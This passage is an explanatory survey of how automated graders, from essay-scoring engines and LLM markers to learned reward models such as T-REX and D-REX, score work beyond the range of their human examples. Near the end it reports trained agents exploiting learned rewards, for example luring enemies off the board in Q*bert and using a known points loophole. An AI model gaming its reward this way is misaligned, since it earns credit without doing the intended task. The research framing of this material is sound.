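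The best-known use of the method is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and which has followed more than 5,000 people. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how the study chose most of them. Children of 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, a college entrance exam for students four or five years older. Few had formally studied algebra. Their scores had clustered near the maximum on the school test but spread out on the SAT as widely as those of ordinary high school students.

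The differences that the SAT uncovered helped predict who would earn a doctorate. Twenty years later, 30 percent of those who had scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part had earned one, compared with 50 percent of those who had scored at least 700 and about 1 percent of the general population. The school tests could not have predicted the difference between the two scoring groups, because both had scored at the top of those tests.

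Doctorates are an imperfect measure of ability, and high scorers may have received more encouragement or better teaching. The two groups also came from different years and regions. But other comparisons give similar results. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of 1,975 children in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. By the age of 33, the highest-scoring quarter had earned significantly more patents, tenured posts at leading universities, and doctorates in mathematics and science than the lowest-scoring quarter. The scores need only predict later achievement, whatever the causes, to show that the harder test measures something real.

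A low ceiling can also mislead researchers into thinking that extra ability makes no difference, because it gives good and outstanding people the same score. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, trace the common belief that ability stops mattering beyond a certain threshold to poorly designed studies. They argue that a fair test needs high ceilings on both the measure of ability and the measure of later success, and estimate that over a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, likewise find little consistent evidence for a threshold above which ability no longer helps creativity. Similarly, when an automated grader gives equal marks to good and excellent work, the extra quality may still matter.

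Above-level testing raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Some of the most gifted children reached the limits of the SAT before they were 13. A more important limit is that the method relies on adults, who can write questions that are too hard for children and still know the answers. For work that is better than the best human work, there is no more capable group of people to write the questions. A harder test is possible only where people can check an answer they couldn't have produced, for instance by timing a program.

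### How the fitted rule continues

Even with an open-ended scale and hard enough tasks, the grader still has to extrapolate to performances unlike any it was fitted to. Suppose it was fitted only to the running times and marks of the five programs, with marks ranging from 2 for 100 seconds to 5 for 40 seconds. Several common kinds of rule reproduce those marks exactly or almost exactly but give different marks to the 10-second program.

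| Fitted rule | Mark for the 40-second program | Mark for the 10-second program |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 6.5 |
| Two marks for each halving of the time | 5 | 9 |
| Decision tree | 5 | 5 |
| Classifier that picks the likeliest mark | 5 | 5 |

The straight line, 7 − t/20, continues the trend past the top of the scale. It still has a ceiling of 7, because no program can take less than zero seconds.

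The rule of two marks per halving has no such limit. It gives the five exemplars 2.4, 3, 3.8, 4.4 and 5, all within 0.4 of the instructor's marks. Human markers often differ by more than that, so it might be impossible to tell from real classroom marks which rule is right. Both rules rank the 10-second program first, but their marks for it differ by 2.5.

A decision tree sorts work by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a program takes less than 45 seconds, and gives each piece the average mark of the exemplars in the same group. An average can't be higher than the highest mark in it, so the tree can't give more than 5. It gives the 10-second program the same mark as the 40-second one, and would give that mark to a one-second program too. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, has the same limit. These methods are popular because they handle irregular data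 well, and within the range of the exemplars they often predict better than a straight line. But outside that range they can't give better work a higher mark, so they can't rank it correctly.

A classifier treats marks as categories and estimates how likely each one is. No exemplar received a 6, so the classifier will not normally choose that mark. Its probabilities may still help rank works that get the top mark. For the 40-second program, it might give 5 a probability of 60 percent, 4.5 a probability of 30 percent and 4 a probability of 10 percent, which average out to 4.75. For the 10-second program, it might give 5 a probability of 98 percent and 4.5 a probability of 2 percent, for an average of 4.99. The averages rank the faster program first, although neither reaches 5. But these probabilities measure how clearly a work belongs in the top category, and that certainty soon approaches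 100 percent, so a good program and a brilliant one may both average 4.999.

### What neural networks do away from their data

Neural networks are harder to predict, because they can follow almost any curve through their training data. Many are built from units called ReLUs, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The network can approximate a curve by adding up many of these bent lines, but beyond the last bend its output follows a straight line.

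Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this straightening tends to happen close to the training data. They proved that the network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero), and that the remaining deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

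For a grader, the network's straight line is better than a decision tree's flat one because it can keep rising. But the result doesn't guarantee that it rises at the right rate, or at all. The networks in the study did badly on targets that keep curving, such as squares, square roots and waves. If users notice no gain below 30 seconds, the true value of faster programs levels off while the network's marks keep rising. If each halving of the running time is worth two marks, the network will underrate very fast programs, however well it matched the curve between 40 and 100 seconds.

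Xu and colleagues also proved when such a network extrapolates correctly. The true relationship must be a straight line, and the training examples must extend in every direction from the origin. With enough such examples, the network learns the right line everywhere. Errors became much larger when the researchers held one input constant or let some inputs vary in only one direction, even though the true relationship was still linear.

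The five programs meet the condition for running time if the programmer first subtracts the average of 66 seconds, as is common practice. Their times then fall on both sides of zero, and 10 seconds lies further out in a direction they already cover. But the safety check never varies among the five, so they no longer meet the condition when it is added as a second input, and the network may still give the shortcut program the wrong mark.

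Other designs build in other assumptions. In the study, networks made of units that level off at high inputs extrapolated well when the true curve levelled off in the same way, and badly otherwise. The researchers also found that networks could succeed on some complicated tasks if people built the right kind of curve into the network's structure or inputs. The five marks can't establish that each halving of the time is equally valuable, but a programmer who knows this from another source can give the network the logarithm of the time, which turns the curve into a straight line.

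The theorems don't directly cover the large language models now used as graders. These models take text as input, and text has no obvious direction of increasing quality to follow past the exemplars. A language model may turn text into internal features that increase with quality, but experiments are needed to test whether those features keep increasing for work better than all the exemplars.

### Why predictions pull the best work towards the average

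The instructor's marks followed running time perfectly. But in most grading, the features a program can measure are only loosely related to quality, so the grader will underrate exceptional work even if its rule is linear and the scale has no maximum.

Suppose that some feature of an essay, such as the range of its vocabulary, has a correlation of 0.7 with the human mark. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The line that makes the squared errors as small as possible is then

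predicted mark = 0.7 × feature

An essay whose vocabulary score is 3 standard deviations above average gets a predicted mark only 2.1 standard deviations above average. This is regression toward the mean. An extreme vocabulary usually has causes besides quality, such as a writer's liking for rare words. If the grader has no other information about an essay, 2.1 is the best guess, because essays with that vocabulary do average 2.1.

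The grader still marks the best essays too low. If marks and features follow a bell curve, about one in ten essays with a feature value of 3 deserves a mark of 3 or more, and the grader marks each of these down by at least 0.9. The average shortfall is larger among all essays that truly deserve a mark of 3. Their average feature value is only 2.1, because the correlation works in both directions. The grader multiplies this by 0.7 again and predicts about 1.5 on average, which gives these essays half the lead they deserve over the average essay. This is one reason automated essay marks tend to bunch in the middle.

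With a single feature, the shrinking doesn't change how the grader ranks the essays, because multiplying every value by 0.7 preserves their order. The shrinking does matter when a mark has to reach a fixed level. If a prize requires a mark 2.5 standard deviations above average, an essay needs a feature value of almost 3.6 to win it.

Stretching the predictions can give the best essays the right mark on average, but it makes the grader less accurate overall. The grader would have to divide the feature by 0.7 instead of multiplying by it, so a feature value of 3 would lead to a mark of 4.3. The typical error for all essays would then rise from 0.71 to 1.02 standard deviations, slightly worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the essays and giving everyone the average mark. Better evidence about each essay is a better solution. With a correlation of 0.9, the best essays' predicted marks would,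 on average, be about four-fifths as far above the mean as their actual marks.

The same effect occurs in ability tests when analysts add an assumption about the population, which pulls the estimates towards the average. In Briggs' Colorado data, the standard deviation of the students' estimated abilities was 1.16 under maximum likelihood, excluding infinite values, and 0.92 with the assumption added.

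Shrinking gives the best guess on average only if the new work comes from the same population as the exemplars. In another of Choi's simulations, the examinees were far more able than the people the models' assumptions were based on. Each method estimated the share of all the questions that an examinee could be expected to get right. The typical error was 0.094 for the usual model, 0.068 for the bounded one and 0.054 for simply counting the correct answers. For these examinees, the pull towards the old average only made the estimates less accurate. A grader that learned from human exemplars would make the same mistake with a batch of AI work that was mostly better than all the exemplars.

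## Automated marking of essays and creative work

Graders that predict marks have been tested longest on essays. Research on these essay graders, known as essay engines, began in the 1960s, and in spring 2024 a single engine marked more than three million essays by Texas schoolchildren. Essay engines and the language models that now compete with them give too much credit to some polished but shallow essays and too little to some outstanding ones.

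### How an engine learns to mark

An essay-scoring engine first turns each essay into numbers, called features. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to graduate school, uses an engine called e-rater. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists some of its features. Several count errors, such as those in grammar, word usage and punctuation, and another is average word length. "Organization" is the logarithm of the number of discourse units, which are passages that each do one job, such as stating the thesis. "Development" is the logarithm of their average length. None of these features depends on whether a point is true, relevant or new.

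Designers of essay-scoring engines have long known that the engines measure stand-ins for the qualities of interest. *Automated Essay Scoring* (Shermis and Burstein, 2003) explains the terms used by Ellis Page, who built the first engine. He called the qualities themselves, such as fluency, "trins", and the things a computer can count "proxes", short for approximations.

Next, the engine needs essays marked by people. *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process* (Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2012) describes how the publisher Pearson trains its Intelligent Essay Assessor. For each essay question, the program weights a combination of features to match the human marks as closely as possible. Agreement with human markers improved until the training set reached about 200 essays and then levelled off. The paper recommends 200 to 300 essays for ordinary use and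 about 500 for important exams, with at least 10 to 20 at each mark. An engine may therefore learn what a top essay looks like from a couple of dozen examples.

Finally, the engine must agree closely enough with human readers on essays it has not seen. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* sets out typical rules. When the engine predicts one reader's marks, its rate of exact matches must be less than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two readers. Its average mark must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the readers' average.

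### Why agreement cannot reveal a better marker

Suppose two readers give identical marks to 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Their marks are correct for 90 essays, but they give a 4 to the other 10, which are unconventional and deserve a 6. Under the Texas rule, an engine must agree with the readers on more than 94 of these essays to pass. An engine that marks every essay correctly agrees with them on only 90 and fails, while one that copies their mistakes agrees on all 100 and passes.

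An engine's marks can match a reader's more often than another reader's do. When Texas readers marked the ideas in eighth-grade essays, two of them gave the same mark 61.5 percent of the time, while one of the engine's two models matched the second reader 69 percent of the time. This suggests that the engine is more consistent than a single reader. But the readers may share a mistaken view of some essays, and the engine would have learned the same mistakes from them.

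The educational psychologist Carl Bereiter raised this problem in his foreword to Shermis and Burstein's book. He thought engines should try to do better than human raters, but asked what would replace human raters as the standard. One answer was to train on marks from experts, though experts have biases too. He mentioned a journal editor who noticed that reviewers never recommended a badly written article but always gave some other reason for rejecting it.

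Bereiter also suggested having professional writers answer the same questions as the students, and training the engine to tell the two groups apart. He cited research by Sarah Friedman in the 1980s, in which raters did not give especially high marks to professional essays mixed in with student ones. He took this as a sign that an engine could improve on the raters, which is plausible if the professionals' essays were better. But professionals may ignore what an exam question asks for, in which case the raters were right. An engine trained to spot professionals would have the same weakness as the critics used in imitation learning, because it could succeed by recognising professional style.

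Evidence from outside the marking process could show whether an engine marks better than human readers. Foltz and colleagues say that agreement with human readers is seldom enough to evaluate an engine, and that Pearson often compares its engine's marks with students' results on later tests. If an engine's marks predicted later writing better than the readers' marks did, that would be a good reason to trust the engine where the two disagreed.

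### Polished essays with shallow arguments

Zhong and colleagues tested how e-rater marks essays unlike those it learned from. They had ten language models each write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions, 2,000 in all. Professional GRE raters marked the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that AI had written any of them, and e-rater marked the same essays. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

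| Model | Average from human raters | Average from e-rater | Top marks from human raters | Top marks from e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 6.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 0% | 1% |

E-rater gave GPT-4o almost five times as many top marks as the human raters did. It also ranked GPT-4o above Gemini, while the raters ranked Gemini higher. Its largest error was on the first Llama model's essays. The raters thought most of them were seriously flawed or worse, but e-rater gave the essays an average of 4, the mark for a competent analysis. This suggests that e-rater had trouble telling good AI essays from bad ones, rather than simply being too generous to excellent work.

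The features help to explain why. GPT-4o's essays had longer words and more discourse units than 200 essays that people had written for the GRE in 2021, before such tools were available. The engine's measure of usage errors was less than half as high for GPT-4o as for the human writers. Jiangang Hao of ETS, who co-wrote the study, explains in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) that such features used to be good indirect signs of reasoning, because students who wrote accurately and organised their essays well often reasoned well too. AI models can write flawless prose around a weak argument, so an engine that keeps the old weights will give such essays inflated marks.

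The engine had little chance to learn better weights from the human essays, because good language and good reasoning usually occurred together in them. Similarly, the safety check never varied among the five programs.

Human writers scored higher than GPT-4o on development, a feature that only measures how long the passages are, though Zhong and colleagues read the result as a strength in structure and coherence. The first Llama model scored higher on development than people did, although the raters thought its essays very poor. Better evidence that the AI essays lacked depth is that trained raters, following a guide whose criteria include insight and compelling reasons, gave them lower marks than e-rater did. This evidence is still indirect, because the raters gave one overall mark and no separate mark for depth.

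Hao argues that the results do not show that e-rater is flawed, since AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is a fair defence of an engine built for supervised exams, where people write their own essays. The defence does not cover using such an engine on work that goes beyond the human examples, where the link between features and quality may no longer hold.

A high mark for an AI essay can be correct. In *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), many teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays above those of students. ChatGPT's essays also used a more varied vocabulary. A marking program that ranked them first would have matched the teachers' ratings, though perhaps only because it rewarded the vocabulary.

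### First-class essays marked down

The main evidence that models give strong essays too little credit comes from OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in 2026. The team asked three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities, which mark out of 100 and award a first, the highest class, for 70 or more. On average, every model marked essays that examiners had given 75 several points lower, and essays that examiners had given 50 several points higher. The spread of the models' marks was between 47 and 82 percent of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Deborah Talmi, who led the project, said in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* that relying on such models would produce grading that "underestimates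 brilliance".

These models differ from e-rater because they were given instructions rather than fitted to marks from the universities. Some also received a rubric and the usual distribution of marks. Their errors therefore show how a general-purpose model applies a marking standard, but provide little evidence of how a rule fitted to marks behaves beyond the range of its examples. The essays were also ordinary student work, within the range examiners see every year.

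Part of the gap would have appeared even if the models had marked perfectly. Human marks contain errors, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, which is regression toward the mean again. Suppose that two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.6 and that their errors are random. The average mark in the collection was 63.5, so essays marked 75 would deserve about

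63.5 + 0.6 × (75 − 63.5) = 70.4

on average. A perfect marker would thus also have given them "several points" less than the examiners did. Its marks would have had 77 percent of the spread of the human ones, which is within the range that OpRaise found. The universities' checks on their examiners probably made the marks more reliable than this, but without knowing how reliable they were, one can't tell how much of the compression is the models' fault.

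Other results show more clearly that the models were at fault. Under the same assumptions, a perfect marker's marks would have correlated at about 0.77 with the examiners'. The three models' combined marks had rank correlations of 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan. The models also gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which had almost no relation to the examiners' marks. These effects were small, but they suggest that an essay with a brilliant argument in plain language could lose marks. Combining the models didn't remove the compression, because their marks agreed closely and had the same errors.

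Better instructions helped only a little. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues report trying 27 sets of instructions on each model, some of which included a warning that language models tend to compress marks towards the average. At each university, the typical error of the best combination of model and instructions was only 9 to 16 percent smaller than the error from giving every essay the average mark, and the worst combination had a larger error than that baseline. Because the team chose the best combinations on the same 153 essays it used to measure them, even this small improvement may be overstated.

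Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found much stronger compression in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year biology essays. They estimated that the models would give about 66 to an essay that a human had marked 50, and about 67 to one marked 80. Random errors by the human markers could explain this only if their marks contained almost no information. Showing the models human marks, with or without the markers' comments, improved the results modestly and inconsistently. Each essay had only one human marker, so the study cannot measure how closely a second one would have agreed.

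Studies of language exams found a similar pattern. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an open-weight model marked 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. It put 27 percent of the high-band essays in the medium band and raised 42 percent of the low-band essays. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compares GPT-4 and e-rater with human raters on several tests. Where raters gave a 6, the top mark, on the GRE or on Praxis, an exam for American teachers, GPT-4's median mark was a 5. Essays with the top mark can only be marked too low, so some errors in this direction are inevitable, but a median of 5 means that GPT-4 marked at least half of these essays below a 6.

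Kay and colleagues cite a contrary result from Usher and Faraon (2025), in which AI marks came closer to human ones as the quality of the work rose. The students had designed questionnaires in teams, and Kay and colleagues suggest that such structured work may be easier to mark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found measures of agreement mostly between 0.30 and 0.80. Such figures can't settle whether models compress marks, because a model can agree well with raters overall and still mark down the few best essays. On balance, compression is the usual finding for the models of 2024 to early 2026, although its size varies greatly and stronger models have since appeared.

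In the same 2025 comparison, e-rater also tended to mark down strong essays by people. Its median score was 4 for TOEFL essays that human raters gave a 5. But it scored GPT-4o's essays too high, so stretching all its scores away from the middle would help strong human writers but inflate the AI essays' scores further.

### Sending unusual essays to human readers

Testing companies do not rely on their engines to mark every response. *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes filters at ETS that pick out "non-scorable" responses, whose odd characteristics make them hard for an engine to mark correctly. Pearson's engine checks each essay before marking it and typically sends it to a person if it seems off-topic, is not in English or is "highly unusual or creative".

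The filter does not seem very good at finding essays that the engine marks badly. Foltz and colleagues tested it on about 24,000 Texas essays on two questions, leaving out those that were too short, and it flagged 1,347. On the first question, the engine matched the human mark on 53.0 percent of flagged essays and 55.2 percent of unflagged ones. On the second, the figures were 58.9 and 60.7 percent. The flagged essays included good work, which the engine did not consistently undervalue. Human readers gave the top mark to 133 flagged essays on the first question and the engine to 105, but on the second question human readers gave it to 39 and the engine to 61.

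Texas has since moved to a hybrid system in which the engine marks every response and a human mark replaces the engine's on about a quarter of them. In spring 2024, 29.2 percent of essays went to human readers. The system chose some at random as a check and others because a statistical model predicted that human readers would disagree with the engine's mark. It sent a smaller group to expert readers because the essays contained many words missing from the training essays or their marks looked odd.

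The confidence rule works much better than Pearson's filter did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the engine's agreement with readers was between 0.81 and 0.92 on randomly chosen essays and between 0.38 and 0.76 on low-confidence ones. But the rule was trained on essays with known engine and human marks, most of them ordinary, so it has little basis for recognising an essay that the engine mismarks for a new reason. Both of the engine's models might confidently give an original essay a 4 because its countable features resemble those of other essays marked 4.

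The other flags mostly catch something besides originality. Readers gave between 97 and 100 percent of the essays flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary a zero for their ideas, and the Texas report suggests that such essays might no longer need a human reader. This would save work, but if the state treated them like other responses that it doesn't send to readers, they would all automatically get zero, including the rare good one. Another flag is for odd marks, which means that an essay is very short but did not get the lowest mark, or that the engine's two models gave it very different marks. Depending on the grade, between 2 and 14 percent of these essays earned a 5 or 6 out of 6 for their ideas.

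Routing an original essay to a human reader protects it only if the system flags the essay and the reader then appreciates it. Readers may not, as Friedman's professional writers illustrate. Even when both steps succeed, the reader has judged the essay's quality and the engine has only passed it on. This is reasonable in a school exam, where most unusual essays are poor and a person can read the rest. It is much less useful for work that no available reader can judge well.

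Routing also teaches the engine little about originality. Texas retrains its engine during the exam period, but it uses the random sample, in which outstanding and unconventional essays are as rare as they are among students generally. ETS is considering a different kind of filter. Hao recommends screening out AI-written essays where exams forbid them, and programs in the GRE study could usually identify such essays with more than 95 percent accuracy when trained on writing from the same model. Screening would keep the inflated marks out of the results, but it would not make the engine better at judging the essays.

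### Scoring originality

Creativity tests ask for the kind of answer that essay-marking engines tend to refer to human markers. In the Alternate Uses Task, people think of as many unusual uses as they can for an object such as a shoe. Trained judges rate each idea, usually from 1 to 5, for how uncommon, remote and clever it is.

Judging thousands of ideas is slow, so researchers have trained language models to predict human ratings. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these scorers. OCSAI was trained on 27,217 answers with human ratings, and CLAUS on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. OCSAI's scores have reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. An older method, which measures how far the proposed use is from the object in meaning, reached only 0.20 in the same comparisons. This method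 needs no rated examples, so it isn't limited by them, but it evidently misses much of what judges mean by originality.

Judges who rated more than 10,000 answers by children agreed more about surprising and clever answers than about unoriginal ones, according to the University of Georgia's *AI could improve assessments of childhood creativity*. When a third grader proposed cutting the brim off a hat to make it look silly, ratings ranged from 1 to 4. Denis Dumas of the university had expected judges to disagree most about the most original ideas. Such disagreement would leave a scorer with unreliable examples at the top of the scale. Judges did differ more over highly original answers from gifted children, who are the most likely to go beyond the examples.

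A greater difficulty may be that very high ratings are rare. Domanti and colleagues used 4,813 ideas for shoes and forks, 1,265 from 81 Italian students and the rest from GPT-4o. Two trained judges, who did not know where the ideas came from, gave 94 percent of them a 2. Only 19 ideas got a 4 or more. An automated scorer trained on ratings like these would have about four highly original ideas per thousand to learn from.

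The study then tested whether scorers fitted to human answers also work on AI answers. OCSAI's scores correlated at 0.59 with the judges' ratings on the students' ideas, but at only 0.28 when GPT-4o's ideas were included. Part of the drop may be because the judges gave nearly all of GPT-4o's ideas the same rating, which leaves little variation to predict. But the scorers also ranked the groups in a different order than the judges did. The researchers used each judge's or scorer's own ratings to divide the students into a more creative half and a less creative half.

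| Rater | GPT-4o | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, full answers | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| OCSAI, core ideas only | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS, core ideas only | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

The judges ranked the more creative students first, but both AI scorers ranked GPT-4o first. Domanti and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, meaning that AI scorers favour AI writing. Their follow-up suggests a simpler cause, that the scorers rewarded detail as a sign of originality, much as e-rater rewarded correct language as a sign of reasoning. Language models tend to elaborate, for example by proposing a miniature Zen garden in a shoe and then explaining how to add the sand and pebbles. When the researchers cut every answer down to its core idea, the more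 creative students came out ahead, though with OCSAI the lead was too small to be statistically clear.

The human judges rated only the full answers, so nobody knows how they would have ranked the core ideas, and they preferred the students' answers by only about a tenth of a point. Detail explains some of the automated scorers' higher marks for AI, but perhaps not all. Domanti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arora and others in which OCSAI still scored AI ideas higher after the same trimming.

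This matters for research that uses such scorers to compare people with AI. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) averages the scores of OCSAI and CLAUS and finds that AI answers are more original on average but much more alike. It warns that the scorers may favour AI. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) uses CLAUS and a scorer for creative problem-solving whose makers had checked it on new problems. But the study had human ratings only for the human answers, and a scorer's success on new problems does not show that it can score AI answers accurately.

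Another approach measures how rare an argument is instead of predicting anyone's ratings. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) scores essays partly on how uncommon their claims, evidence and structure are. Human and AI essays got almost the same average score, which the paper interprets to mean that the score reflects the argument and not its author. Such a method can give an argument a high score even if no training essay contained anything like it. But rarity is only one of the things judges look for, and foolish claims can also be rare.

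## Learning from comparisons which of two pieces of work is better

In the creativity study by Domanti and colleagues, two judges gave 94 percent of the ideas the same mark. If they had instead picked the more original idea in each pair, a method with no top mark, they would have had to separate many ideas that a five-point scale lumps together.

### A score with no top

A program that learns from such choices usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, called the loss, which for each pair is

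loss = log(1 + exp(−lead))

where "lead" is the score of the work that the judge preferred minus the score of the other. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A lead of one point reduces it to 0.31 and a lead of three points to 0.05, but no lead reduces it to zero. A mark of 6 out of 6 gives the program a value to aim for and stop at, whereas a verdict that program E beats program D puts no upper limit on E's score.

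If the judge's choices never conflict, widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit, so the scores would grow without limit, much as a perfect test result leads to an infinite estimate of ability. Programmers prevent this by stopping the training early or penalising large scores. The size of a gap then depends partly on their decision, so these graders rank pieces of work more reliably than they measure how much better one is than another.

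Comparisons also rule out scoring rules that rate every example highly without scoring the better ones higher. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) calculate in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that if each comparison eliminates a random half of the remaining rules, seven are enough to remove 99 percent of them. The five programs supply ten pairs, but these are far from random, because all ten support the conclusion that faster is better.

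Because the safety check cancels out of every pair, training raises the value of speed but leaves the value of the check where it started. Suppose the check's value started at zero and training ends with the grader giving one point for every 20 seconds saved. The fast program, at 10 seconds, then scores 1.5 points more than program E, so the grader predicts that the instructor would prefer it 82 percent of the time. The fast program rightly ranks above all five exemplars. The shortcut program gets the same score and so also ranks above them, which is wrong if the check protects important data.

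### Learning good play from ranked bad play

Brown and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner can use a ranking of examples to perform much better than those examples. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), first learns a scoring rule from a few ranked attempts at a task. A second program then practises the task to raise its score under that rule.

Twelve attempts give only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network that works from screen images. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short clips from the attempts and labels a clip from a better attempt as better than a clip from a worse one. Some of these labels are wrong, since poor players have good moments. In most of the video games, the clip from the better attempt also had to start at least as late as the other clip, to avoid comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one. The network scores every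 frame, and training adjusts the scores until each clip's total predicts the ranking.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games and three simulated robots that had to run forward. The examples came from programs at an early stage of learning. The researchers ranked these examples by their true results but hid the game score from the network. The table gives the average result of the best of three training runs for each game.

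| Game | Best example | Program trained by T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The trained program beat the best example in seven of the eight games, while the imitation method GAIL beat it in none. Among the robots, a simulated cheetah learned to run 46.9 units from examples that reached at most 12.5, and 143.4 units from examples that reached at most 89.9. With the better of its two sets of examples, a four-legged robot covered only 7.3 units, while the best example covered 54.6.

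The researchers also used the network to score attempts much better than any it had seen. Predicted and true results rose together in five of the games, but the match was weaker in Hero, Pong and Q*bert. In Pong, the network had learned to give higher scores to long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the trained program still earned a very high score, because it found a way to gain points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No example had shown this trick, so the program's score is poor evidence that the network could recognise better play.

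T-REX also worked with less accurate rankings. When crowd workers compared the attempts, the majority judged 59 to 88 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the game. The trained program still beat the best example in five of the eight games. With examples from human novices, it beat the best novice in three of five games. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing goals.

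Most of these examples were very weak. The best Beam Rider example scored 1,332, while an earlier study had used one that scored 19,844, far above what T-REX achieved. The results show that learning from a ranking of poor attempts can lead to much better performance, but they give less reason to expect the same from examples near the limit of human skill.

### Rankings made by adding noise

T-REX needs someone to rank the attempts. Its successor, D-REX, produces its own ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a program to imitate them, then has the imitator make attempts with different shares of its actions chosen at random. D-REX ranks these attempts on the assumption that more random actions make an attempt worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The trained programs beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, although the Q*bert program exploited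 a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

Noise usefully varies things that the demonstrators always did the same way. Random changes to the five programs would sometimes delete the safety check, and because the altered versions would rank lower, the grader would learn to value the check. It would also learn to value any pointless habit that all the programmers shared. A more serious limitation is that noise only produces attempts worse than the imitator's. The ranking therefore contains no evidence about work better than the demonstrations, and D-REX relies entirely on the trend continuing. *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method to train a program that generates dances. Random movements plausibly make a dance worse, but it is less obvious that a dance is excellent because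 it lacks them.

The D-REX paper also proves a condition that guarantees a better result than the average demonstration, for scoring rules that add up weighted features:

shortfall of the demonstrations > feature gap + 2 × largest error / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the average demonstration falls below the best possible result. The feature gap is the largest difference between the trained program's behavior and the best possible program's on any feature in the rule. The largest error is the learned rule's biggest misjudgment of any single situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

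Suppose γ is 0.99 and the feature gap is 2. If the demonstrations fall short by 10 points, the condition holds as long as no error exceeds 0.04. If they fall short by 4 points, the limit drops to 0.01. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the grader must be to guarantee an improvement. Nobody can check the condition from the demonstrations alone, because the largest error may occur in a situation that none of them reached.

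### Summaries that readers preferred to human ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied comparisons to writing. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned from tens of thousands of these choices. They then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing.

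Readers preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43 percent of the time. When the researchers applied their method to a larger model, readers preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time, even after a correction for their greater length.

This grader had to extrapolate less than the result might suggest, because the researchers kept collecting comparisons as the model improved. These included the model's own summaries, so the labellers were judging work that was often better than the human examples. Those examples were also not a high standard, since Reddit users had written them quickly. Still, the study shows that people can recognise better summaries than the ones available for imitation, and that a grader can learn to do the same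 from their comparisons.

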